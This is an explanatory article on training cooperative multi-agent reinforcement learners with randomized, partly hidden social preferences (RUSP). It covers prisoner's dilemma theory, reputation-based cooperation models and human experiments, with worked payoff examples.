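# Emergent reciprocity from randomized and heterogeneous social preferences

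## Why do selfish learning agents fail to cooperate, and what would reciprocity change?

Randomized and heterogeneous social preferences are used to train artificial agents together so that they may learn to cooperate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and gradually favors those that earn it the most reward. With a social preference, its reward also includes a share of what other agents earn, and the preference sets the size of that share. Bowen Baker of OpenAI redrew the shares in every training episode and gave each agent only noisy observations of them, a method called randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP). Other researchers gave each agent in a population its own lasting preference, expressed as a social value orientation (SVO). Both lines of work date from 2020 and respond to the fact that agents that learn only from their own reward usually stop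 cooperating in games where cooperation would earn them all more.

### Social dilemmas

Game theorists call a game a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting, or fears exploitation if it cooperates, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950. The name comes from a later story about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed.

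The main experiments on RUSP, which Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, describes, use these payoffs (the first number in each cell goes to the player choosing the row):

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| Defect | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the co-player (the other agent in the game) cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 2. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 0 instead of −2. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 2 in either case, while raising the co-player's by 4. Two players who each reason this way both defect and get 0 apiece, when they could have had 2 apiece by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

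In a two-player game, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for the exploited cooperator. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts such a game as a social dilemma when R is greater than both P and S, when 2R is greater than T + S (so steady cooperation yields more than taking turns at exploitation), and when there is at least one motive to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed and fear as the payoff differences T − R and P − S. The three standard games differ in which of these differences is positive.

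| Game | R | T | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Baker's payoffs) | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt (Leibo and colleagues) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken (Leibo and colleagues) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to exploit a cooperator, since hunting the stag together is the best outcome for both players. But a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, so a player who doubts their partner hunts a hare instead. In chicken, a player would rather give way to a defector but take advantage of a cooperator. The prisoner's dilemma combines the fear of cooperating alone with the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and is the hardest of the three.

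Cooperation outside such tables is rarely a single move, so Leibo and colleagues extended the definition to games in which cooperating takes a series of actions. In one of them, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other agent for a while. Firing earns no points, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time. When the researchers played aggressive policies against peaceful ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

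### Repeated play

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's defection in later rounds. This encourages cooperation only when nobody knows which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, defection is the best move in round ten because nothing follows it. Both players can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round nine will affect round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

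An uncertain ending breaks the chain. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. Discounting each later payoff by a factor of δ comes to the same thing mathematically. Now take a co-player who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, a strategy known as grim trigger. Cooperating with this co-player forever is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

while defecting at once earns 4 and then 0 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, that is, when δ is at least one half. Baker's training games end with probability 0.1 after each round, so δ is 0.9 and the comparison is 20 against 4.

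Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, but it is one of many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the folk theorem implies that for any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in that fraction of the rounds. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Patient selfish players can cooperate in theory, but a given learning process may not lead them to do so.

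### Strategies, naive and reciprocal

Three simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-defect and always-cooperate do what their names suggest, while tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe such strategies by p, the chance of cooperating after the co-player has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the co-player has defected. The difference p − q, the strategy's degree of reciprocity, measures how much its cooperation depends on the co-player's.

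| Strategy | p | q | Degree of reciprocity | Best reply to it at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | Defect, for 0 a round |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | Defect, for 4 a round |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate, for 2 a round |

A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a co-player that always cooperates or always defects, but tit-for-tat gives it one. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains 2 in the first round and loses 4 in the next, when it must cooperate while its co-player retaliates. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 3.6, more than the initial gain.

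A policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) is conditional if its choice to cooperate depends on what the co-player does. In direct reciprocity, an agent treats a co-player as that co-player has treated it. In indirect reciprocity, an agent treats a co-player as it has seen that co-player treat others, which requires some memory of reputations. A naive cooperator cooperates with everyone, including defectors. Reciprocal and naive cooperators behave identically when they play copies of themselves, because everybody always cooperates, so telling them apart requires testing them against a defector. Baker therefore ran the trained agents against a fixed always-defect policy and a fixed always-cooperate policy and compared how often they defected against each.

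### Why independent learners drift to defection

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. Each agent's policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in the direction that would have earned more reward. In self-play, an agent's co-players are copies of itself, so they improve as it does. This works very well for two-sided contests such as Go. The usual approach is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*).

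*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard demonstration in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its "naive learner" raises its own expected return step by step, treating the other agent's current policy as fixed. Across 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended in mutual defection. The researchers supplied the exact direction of improvement at each step, so noisy estimates were not the cause. Large language models start out more cooperative because they have absorbed human habits of cooperation, but they also end up playing selfishly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning on three two-player dilemmas, and average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three. They had relabelled the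 prisoner's dilemma moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let x₁ be how often the learner cooperates in the long run and x₂ how often its co-player does. If the co-player's forgiveness is q₂ and its degree of reciprocity is r₂, then x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁. The learner pays 2 whenever it cooperates and receives 4 whenever the co-player does, so its average payoff per round is

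4x₂ − 2x₁ = 4q₂ + (4r₂ − 2)x₁.

More cooperation raises an agent's own payoff only if r₂ is greater than one half. Wolfe and Plotkin show that the general threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives. Their result is for long-run averages; with a 0.9 chance of another round, the threshold is slightly higher, about 0.56.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so its degree of reciprocity is near zero. Each learner therefore finds that cooperating lowers its own reward by 2 and brings almost nothing in return, and it cooperates less. Once both defect nearly always, neither sees enough cooperative moves to learn how to respond to them, so they don't develop the conditional behaviour that would make cooperation rewarding.

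Selfish agents can learn to cooperate when their co-player's behavior rewards it. An agent trained against a fixed tit-for-tat player learns to cooperate, as Baker notes, and one that meets always-defect half the time and tit-for-tat the other half should learn to follow its partner's lead. Selfish self-play does not produce that variety of partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. Agents learned to cooperate with one another when they spent half their episodes with another learner and half with a simple player that had randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. Agents that met only another learner ended up in mutual defection, as did agents that faced the mixed pool but were told each co-player's identity in advance.

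Selfish learners strongly tend to collapse into defection, as Baker's selfish baseline did, but there are exceptions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. They proved that if the initial estimates are suitably optimistic, self-play can move from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. When the estimates come from purely random play, always-defect is the only stable outcome, which fits the arithmetic above because a random co-player does not reciprocate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners and got universal defection when all of them learned at the same speed. When the speeds varied widely, the population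 reached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. The slow learners had kept their initial reciprocity long enough for cooperation to earn the others more reward. For two learners, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection that depend on the learning rate and the discount factor.

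### Weights on other agents' rewards

One remedy is to train each agent on its own payoff plus w times the co-player's, where w is the agent's social preference. Cooperating still lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the co-player's by 4, so it changes the agent's reward by 4w − 2. In a single round, whatever the co-player does, the agent therefore earns more reward by cooperating if w is above one half and by defecting if w is below it.

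Du and colleagues describe an older version of the idea, from Chen and Kempe (2008), in which an agent's reward is 1 − β times its own payoff plus β times the group's average. For two players, w = β/(2 − β), so β has to exceed two thirds for cooperation to win outright in the game above. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) reported that agents with prosocial rewards of this kind solve stag hunts better than selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues (2018) tried a less generous motive, inequity aversion, which reduces an agent's reward when it earns more than the others (guilt) and when it earns less (envy). The best mixture of guilt and envy varied from game to game, and they had to search for it.

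These methods held the weights fixed for a whole population, and a fixed weight alone does not lead an agent to treat cooperators and defectors differently. With w well above one half, the agent does best to cooperate even with a partner who always defects, which is naive cooperation. A smaller weight makes reciprocity easier to sustain: at w = 0.25, the degree of reciprocity a co-player needs before cooperating with it is worthwhile falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. But two untrained agents begin with almost no reciprocity, so they can still end up defecting before either becomes reciprocal enough.

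Baker objects to training purely prosocial agents on practical grounds. Agents that have only met cooperators have no experience of defection, so nobody can predict what they will do when an uncooperative human, or an agent from a careless or malicious developer, exploits them.

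## Why can doubt about a partner's motives make a self-interested player cooperate?

When two selfish players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect from the start. In a ten-round game, this argument requires that each player be certain the other will defect in round ten, whatever happens in round nine. Yet people who play the game in laboratories usually cooperate for a while, and earn more than they would by defecting throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explained this by removing the certainty. It showed that two selfish players can cooperate for most of a long game if one of them thinks there is a small chance that the other is a different sort of player.

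### A chance of meeting tit-for-tat

Take the payoffs 2, 0, −2 and 4 again, with n rounds left to play. A selfish player faces a co-player who plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. (Here p is a belief about the co-player, unlike the p in the table of strategies above.) The player could defect in every round. Or the player could open with cooperation, copy the co-player's last move from then on, and defect in the last round whatever has happened. The totals are:

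| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 4 | 0 |
| Cooperate, copy, defect in the last round | 2n + 2 | −2 |

On average, the cooperative plan earns p(2n + 2) − 2(1 − p) and constant defection earns 4p. Cooperating earns more when 2np > 2, which means p > 1/n. With ten rounds left, the break-even chance is 10%, where both plans earn 0.4 on average. The break-even chance is 50% with two rounds left and 1% with a hundred.

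The threshold falls with length because the player risks only one loss from testing the partner, however long the game is. Someone who opens with cooperation against a defector loses 2 points and then stops cooperating. Someone who finds a tit-for-tat player ends up 2n − 2 points ahead of what constant defection would have earned. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) gives the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as L/(L + (n − 1)G), where L is the loss from cooperating once with a defector and G is the gain per round from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Here L and G are both 2, so the threshold is 1/n.

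### Why a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat

The example assumes that a co-player who isn't playing tit-for-tat always defects, but a selfish co-player could do much better. Suppose ten rounds remain and the other player is following the cooperative plan. A co-player who always defects earns 4 points, while one who plays tit-for-tat for eight rounds and defects in the ninth earns 20.

The other player can foresee this and may want to defect in round eight. In the ordinary game, this reasoning continues back to round one. Kreps and colleagues proved that it stops well before round one if the game is long enough. Their players are Row, who may be a tit-for-tat player, and Column, who assigns this probability p. They looked for a sequential equilibrium, in which each move is the player's best from that point on, given their beliefs, and players update their beliefs from what they see by Bayes'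 rule wherever it applies. With the payoffs above, the proof runs as follows.

Once it is common knowledge that Row is selfish (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), backward induction applies to the rest of the game, so both players earn 0 from then on. A selfish Row reveals that it is selfish by defecting after Column cooperates or cooperating after Column defects, because a tit-for-tat player does neither.

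Column can always cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Column cooperated in the previous round, this strategy earns 2n against a tit-for-tat Row and loses at most 2 against a selfish one, so Column's expected payoff is at least 2pn − 2. If Column defected in the previous round, a tit-for-tat Row will retaliate in this one, and Column's expected payoff is at least 2p(n − 1) − 4.

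Row can always copy Column, and a player who does so never finishes more than 6 points behind. Row can therefore count on at least 2p(n − 1) − 10. Now suppose Column has just cooperated and a selfish Row is thinking of defecting. Defecting earns at most 4 at once and nothing later. Cooperating loses at most 2 at once and leaves n − 1 rounds, from which Row can count on at least 2p(n − 2) − 10. So Row does better to cooperate whenever 2p(n − 2) − 12 is greater than 4, or

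n > 8/p + 2.

If Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is a tit-for-tat player, a selfish Row imitates one perfectly as long as more than 82 rounds remain. At 1%, more than 802 rounds must remain. Column learns nothing about Row's type during this time because both types behave identically.

Kreps and colleagues also show that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on p but not on the length of the game. If p is again 10%, then in any equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for the players, nobody defects while more than 83 rounds remain, so both cooperate for more than nine tenths of a thousand-round game. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are very cautious. In their example, with slightly different payoffs and a Row who is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although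 Column should defect only in the last one.

Cooperation can survive even when Column knows that Row is selfish, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still acts like a tit-for-tat player in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column pretends to be deceived because Column benefits too. Kreps and colleagues extend this to longer chains of who knows what about whom. Cooperation survives until near the end of the game as long as Row's selfishness is not common knowledge.

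Play becomes less predictable in the last rounds. Cooper and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which selfish players cooperate with some probability in each round, so some of them stop cooperating along the way. If 10% of players are truly cooperative and selfish players cooperate in the current round with probability 40%, a player sees cooperation 46% of the time. After seeing it, the player estimates a 10/46, or about 22%, chance that the co-player is truly cooperative. More rounds of cooperation raise this estimate. With these payoffs, it must reach at least 50% by the second-to-last round for a selfish player to keep cooperating in that round, because cooperating brings 2 points and then a chance of 4, while defecting brings 4 immediately.

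### A co-player who enjoys cooperating

A rational player would not follow tit-for-tat to the end, whatever the payoffs for a single round, because it involves cooperating in the last round with a co-player who is about to defect. Kreps and colleagues therefore tried a version in which both players are rational, but each thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperating with a cooperator more than exploiting one. In the terms of the previous section, such a player has no greed but still has fear, and two of them would face a stag hunt. Kreps and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds and each treats any earlier defection as proof that the other is selfish.

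This version gives weaker results than the one with a possible tit-for-tat player. Cooperation requires each player to be unsure of the other's motives. If everyone knows that Row is selfish, Row will defect in the last round, and a Column who enjoys cooperating only with cooperators will defect as well, so the game unravels as before. Even when both players are unsure, constant defection remains an equilibrium, because a player who enjoys mutual cooperation still defects when expecting the other to defect. With a possible tit-for-tat player, every sequential equilibrium of a long game is mostly cooperative.

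A fixed weight on the co-player's payoff does not make a player enjoy cooperating in this conditional way, at least in the game used here. In a single round, a player with a weight above one half does better to cooperate whatever the co-player does, and a player with a smaller weight does better to defect. Cooper and colleagues note that altruists who cooperate regardless give a selfish player no reason to build a reputation. Training with random weights, as in RUSP, is therefore not a direct application of the 1982 result.

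### Experiments with people

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation argument by varying people's chances of meeting an actual tit-for-tat player. The experiment had four treatments, and participants made 200 choices in each (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017, *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

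| Treatment | Games | Chance that the partner is a tit-for-tat computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Strangers | 200 single rounds | None |

People cooperated most in Computer50 and least in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 fell in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other. By the end of the session, people in all three ten-round treatments cooperated in more than 60% of first-round choices. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and dropped below 10% in the last round.

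With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, the simple threshold for a ten-round game is about 13%. A 50% chance of meeting tit-for-tat, far above this threshold, increased cooperation, while a 0.1% chance, far below it, made no measurable difference. Yet people in Computer0 still cooperated much more than those in Strangers. They evidently expected some of the other humans to cooperate. This expectation was reasonable, since Andreoni and Miller found that some cooperation persisted through all 200 single rounds, where nobody could build a reputation. They call this natural tendency to cooperate "homemade altruism".

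Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, provide a rough estimate of such expectations. They had people play an eight-round game in which one player decides whether to lend and the other whether to repay, and they gave a small share of borrowers payoffs that made them prefer repaying. In equilibrium, selfish borrowers repay early on to look trustworthy, then default more and more often. Players departed from the exact equilibrium as if they already believed that others would cooperate against their interests about 17% of the time. A similar belief about meeting a tit-for-tat player would be enough to justify cooperating in the ten-round dilemma above.

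Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *Conjecture, Uncertainty, and Cooperation in Prisoners-Dilemma Games*, got a less favorable result. They separately varied doubt about whether the opponent might play tit-for-tat and doubt about the opponent's payoffs, to test both 1982 models. Each kind of doubt increased cooperation only in fairly restricted situations. People cooperated much more than the models predicted, and more when they were certain of their opponent's payoffs. Embrey and colleagues nevertheless group this experiment with Andreoni and Miller's as support for the reputation argument, because in both, people's choices depended on whom they thought they were facing.

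In 2020, a referee for the NeurIPS machine learning conference cited Kahn and Murnighan in a review of Baker's paper on RUSP, and asked for more theoretical grounding and a fuller account of earlier work on uncertain rewards. The paper does cite Kreps and colleagues, but Baker says human trials later validated their models. That claim is too strong, because doubt about payoffs, the kind closest to RUSP, did little to increase cooperation among Kahn and Murnighan's players.

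Cooper and colleagues found that few players followed the predicted pattern. They had 40 people play 20 single rounds, each against a new opponent, and 30 others play two games of ten rounds. Cooperation averaged 22% in the last ten single rounds, against 52% and 57% in the two ten-round games, so repetition increased cooperation. But in the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation starts at almost 70% and falls below 10% by round five. In the experiment it stayed above 50% through round nine and was still above 20% in round ten. Only 3 of the 30 pairs played in a way that fitted the theory. In the other 27 pairs, someone cooperated after a defection or in the last round.

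Experience brings people somewhat closer to the theory. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalyzed five earlier experiments and ran their own, with up to 30 games per person. People gradually learned to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as their partner did, and to defect from then on. With experience, they moved that round earlier. In the eight-round games with the more favorable payoffs, the first kind of learning was so strong that cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90%, even as it declined in the final rounds.

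The same experiment supports the idea that cooperation depends on how confident a player must be that the partner will reciprocate. Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that this minimum confidence was about 40% in both a four-round game and an eight-round game. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both. If people cooperated in long games only because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game.

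It is less clear that people cooperate because they are uncertain. Embrey and colleagues report an experiment by Cox and others (2015) in which the players who moved first could see how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. This should have reduced any benefit of pretending to be cooperative, yet cooperation went up. Perhaps the records showed that many partners really did reciprocate. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found many such people when 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. For about a week, players began defecting earlier and earlier in each game, but then this unravelling stopped. About 40% of the players kept avoiding it even when doing so cost them a significant amount. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, selfish players do most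 of the cooperating, and a small chance that their partner is a cooperative type is enough to make them do so. In this experiment, a large minority seems to have really been cooperative.

People also differ in how likely a partner must be to cooperate before they will cooperate themselves. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, describe each person by this threshold. In a two-round game, some people who would defect in a single round cooperate in the first round so that their partner will think they are more cooperative than they are. Moving some of the stakes to the second round reduces what they give up by doing this and increases what they can gain. In the experiments, joint earnings were highest when about 60% of the stakes were in the second round.

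### From equilibrium to learning

The players in these proofs already know what strategy each type of co-player would follow, and they choose the best response to it. Kreps and colleagues do not explain how players would come to behave this way, or where the chance of a tit-for-tat player comes from. Later work on evolution takes up both questions. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated an evolving population playing a game of known length. Partial cooperation could last a long time, but defectors eventually exploited it and wiped it out. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman modeled rational and tit-for-tat players evolving together, so the uncertainty arises within the model.

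At first, learning agents have no theory of their co-players, and there are no reciprocators to be uncertain about. Baker's selfish agents ended up defecting, although their games end at random and cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when players have no doubt about each other's motives.

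## How does training with randomized, partly hidden preferences work?

RUSP makes motives uncertain during training by changing the agents' preferences each episode while keeping the rules of the game the same. An episode is one complete game, which lasts ten rounds on average in the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

### One episode, step by step

Before each episode, Baker's training program sets up the agents' preferences as follows:

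1. It sorts the agents into groups. The group sizes come from an integer partition, a way of writing the number of agents as a sum of whole numbers. Three agents have the partitions 3, 2 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1, and each is equally likely.
2. For each agent, it draws a weight for the agent's own reward and one for the reward of every other member of its group. Each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents outside the group get a weight of zero.
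3. It divides each agent's weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The resulting table is the reward transformation matrix, T, and row i holds agent i's weights. (This T has nothing to do with the temptation payoff.)
4. For each agent and each entry of the matrix, it draws a noise level between 0 and σmax, the maximum uncertainty. The agent sees the entry with a random, normally distributed error of that size added, together with the noise level itself.

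The agents then play the ordinary game. If the game gives the agents rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ in a round, agent i trains on Tᵢ₁r₁ + Tᵢ₂r₂ + Tᵢ₃r₃.

Suppose three agents draw the partition 2 + 1, with agents 1 and 2 together and agent 3 alone. Agents 1 and 2 play one round of the prisoner's dilemma while agent 3 sits out. Agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates.

| | Weights drawn for agents 1, 2, 3 | Row of T | Game payoff | Training reward |
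|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 4 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | −2 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.4 |
| Agent 3 | 0, 0, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 has exploited agent 2, but agent 2's training reward is positive. If agent 2 had also defected, both would have received 0, so training makes agent 2 more likely to cooperate when it has these weights.

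*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar matrix for a different purpose. Its agents sign a contract to hand over shares of their actual payoffs, which leaves the total unchanged. RUSP involves no transfers. Its weights only affect what the agents learn from, and the total can change, here from 2 to 2.9.

Each agent sees a noisy version of this whole matrix, including the relationships between other agents. Suppose agent 1's weight on agent 2 is 0.25. Agent 1 might have a noise level of 0.4 for that entry and see 0.7, while agent 2 might have a noise level of 0.05 and see 0.27. Agent 2 would then know more than agent 1 about how much agent 1 gains from helping agent 2.

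The noisy entries can be negative or greater than 1, and a row may not sum to 1. A referee of Baker's paper asked whether this could bias the agents. It probably matters little, because the agents train on noisy rows from the start and rescaling a row cannot add information.

### Why the agents come in groups

Baker calls the choice of distributions "rather arbitrary" and kept it the same in every experiment. The simplest alternative to partitioning is to fill the whole matrix with random weights, so that every agent has some stake in every other agent's reward. Baker expected that clearly separated groups would make agents better at forming coalitions, and a later test in a five-player game supports this. The groups are soft teams, in which members share rewards unevenly and an agent may weigh a teammate's reward more heavily than its own. All weights are zero or positive, although the method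 also allows negative ones.

Partitioning also regularly produces episodes in which every agent is alone in its group and therefore completely selfish, which matters at least as much for reciprocity. This happens in half of two-player episodes, a third of three-player episodes and a seventh of five-player episodes. It would essentially never happen with a fully random matrix, because every agent would put some weight on every other agent.

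### How often cooperation pays in a single round

In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, let s be the weight an agent puts on its own payoff, so that 1 − s is its weight on the co-player's. Cooperating costs the agent 2 and gives the co-player 4, which changes the agent's training reward by

−2s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 6s.

This is positive when s is below 2/3. In a single round, an agent with s below 2/3 does best to cooperate whatever the co-player does, and an agent with s above 2/3 does best to defect. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier preference threshold of one half, where the agent's own payoff always had a weight of 1, because at s = 2/3 the co-player's payoff counts half as much as the agent's own.

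Willis and colleagues define a game's "symmetrical self-interest level" as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still having a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 and gives the co-player 3, so the level is 3/4. In general, it is the benefit divided by the sum of benefit and cost. They note that repeating the game a known number of times doesn't change the level, because of backward induction.

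An agent in a shared group has s above 2/3 only if the weight drawn for itself is more than twice the weight drawn for its co-player. With two independent draws between 0 and 1, this happens 1/4 of the time, so cooperation is the better choice in the other 3/4. Half of all two-player episodes put the agents in separate groups, where defection is always better. Overall, cooperation is the better choice in 3/8 of episodes.

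The two agents draw their weights separately, so their motives often differ. Cooperating is the best choice for both agents in 28% of episodes, for only one in 19%, and for neither in 53%. In a quarter of shared groups, an agent's s is below 1/3. Its training reward then rises when the co-player defects against it, because the co-player's gain outweighs the agent's loss.

If three agents take turns playing in pairs, the same comparison applies to each pair, because normalizing a row doesn't change the ratio between two of its weights. A given pair shares a group in 4/9 of episodes, so an agent does best to cooperate with a particular co-player in 1/3 of them.

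Repetition makes these motives less clear-cut, because even a small stake in the co-player's payoff lowers the degree of reciprocity an agent needs for cooperation to be worthwhile. At s = 0.75, any reciprocity above 0.2 is enough. RUSP therefore exposes agents to a range of motives, from generosity that needs no return to cooperation that is worthwhile only with a strong reciprocator.

### Why hiding the weights should make agents reactive

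An agent that knew its weights exactly could often ignore its co-player, cooperating when s is low and defecting when it is high. Baker hides the weights to give agents a reason to watch their co-players, and explains the idea with a cooperative game in which agents must complete a shared task, drawn at random at the start. If everyone knows the task and who their teammates are, each can do its part without looking at the others. If only one agent knows the task, the others have to follow its lead.

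Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, had already run an experiment of this kind. Two agents moved around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two types, and had to collect all the objects of one type. Only the agent called the principal knew which type to collect. Both agents received the same reward, and in one version they paid a penalty of 0.4 whenever the principal moved. These were the average scores in that version:

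| Team | Joint reward |
|---|---|
| Assistant also knows the task | 4.0 |
| Assistant must infer the task | 3.6 |
| Assistant must infer the task but has no memory | 2.0 |
| Principal alone | 1.2 |

The assistant that had to infer the task earned 3.2 of its team's 3.6 points, so it had learned to infer what to collect after seeing the principal move very little. Much of its success came from memory. But the two agents always shared the same reward, so the assistant never had to infer whether the principal's goals conflicted with its own.

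Many games have no task to hide. Baker points out that setting a task amounts to choosing a reward function, so random reward weights can create hidden information in any game, even one with fixed payoffs. An agent that doesn't know whether another is "friend or foe" must then react to how cooperative that agent is.

How much an agent has to rely on this depends on its noise level. Suppose the noise level is a standard deviation and an agent sees its weight on a co-player as 0.4. At a noise level of 0.1, the agent can infer from this observation alone that the two are more than 99% likely to share a group. At a noise level of 1, the chance is about 51%, barely higher than before the observation.

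Now take an agent whose view is too noisy to be of any use. Its co-player sees the matrix clearly and, for simplicity, cooperates only when its own s is below 2/3. The uninformed agent can learn about its own weights from the co-player's first move:

| What the agent has seen | Chance that the two share a group | Expected weight on its own payoff | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
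| Nothing yet | 50% | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Co-player cooperated | 100% | 0.5 | +1 |
| Co-player defected | 20% | 0.9 | −1.4 |

The agent does best to copy what its co-player did, even if it cares only about the current round. This result depends on partitioning, which ensures that either both agents have a stake in each other or neither does. If two agents always shared a group, their weights would be unrelated, and the co-player's cooperation would give the agent no reason to think that its own s was low.

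It also depends on one agent knowing more than the other. RUSP draws noise separately for each agent because if both had the same noisy view, neither could learn anything about the matrix by watching the other. Agents in the earlier experiment by Weis and colleagues had to work out which strategy their co-player was following, while agents in RUSP are also uncertain about their own training objectives.

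However, once uninformed agents copy their co-players, a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate with them, so cooperation no longer proves that the two share a group. In the example, copying remains worthwhile for the current round alone only if selfish co-players cooperate less than 37.5% of the time. Above that rate, the uninformed agent needs another reason to cooperate, such as the prospect that its co-player will reciprocate in later rounds. Hidden weights can therefore more easily explain how conditional behavior starts than why it lasts.

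Baker hypothesizes a link between hidden relationships and reactive behavior and tests it experimentally, but does not prove it. The NeurIPS area chair thought the paper could be accepted but shared the referee's wish for more theory, warning that without it the work risked coming across as "unprincipled hackery".

### Testing agents without any preferences

RUSP can produce the original selfish game. In that game, T has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each agent receives only its own reward, and all noise levels are zero. The policy takes the noisy weights and noise levels as inputs, so Baker can set them to these values after training and watch the agents play the unmodified game. If they cooperate there, it cannot be because their reward includes a share of the co-player's.

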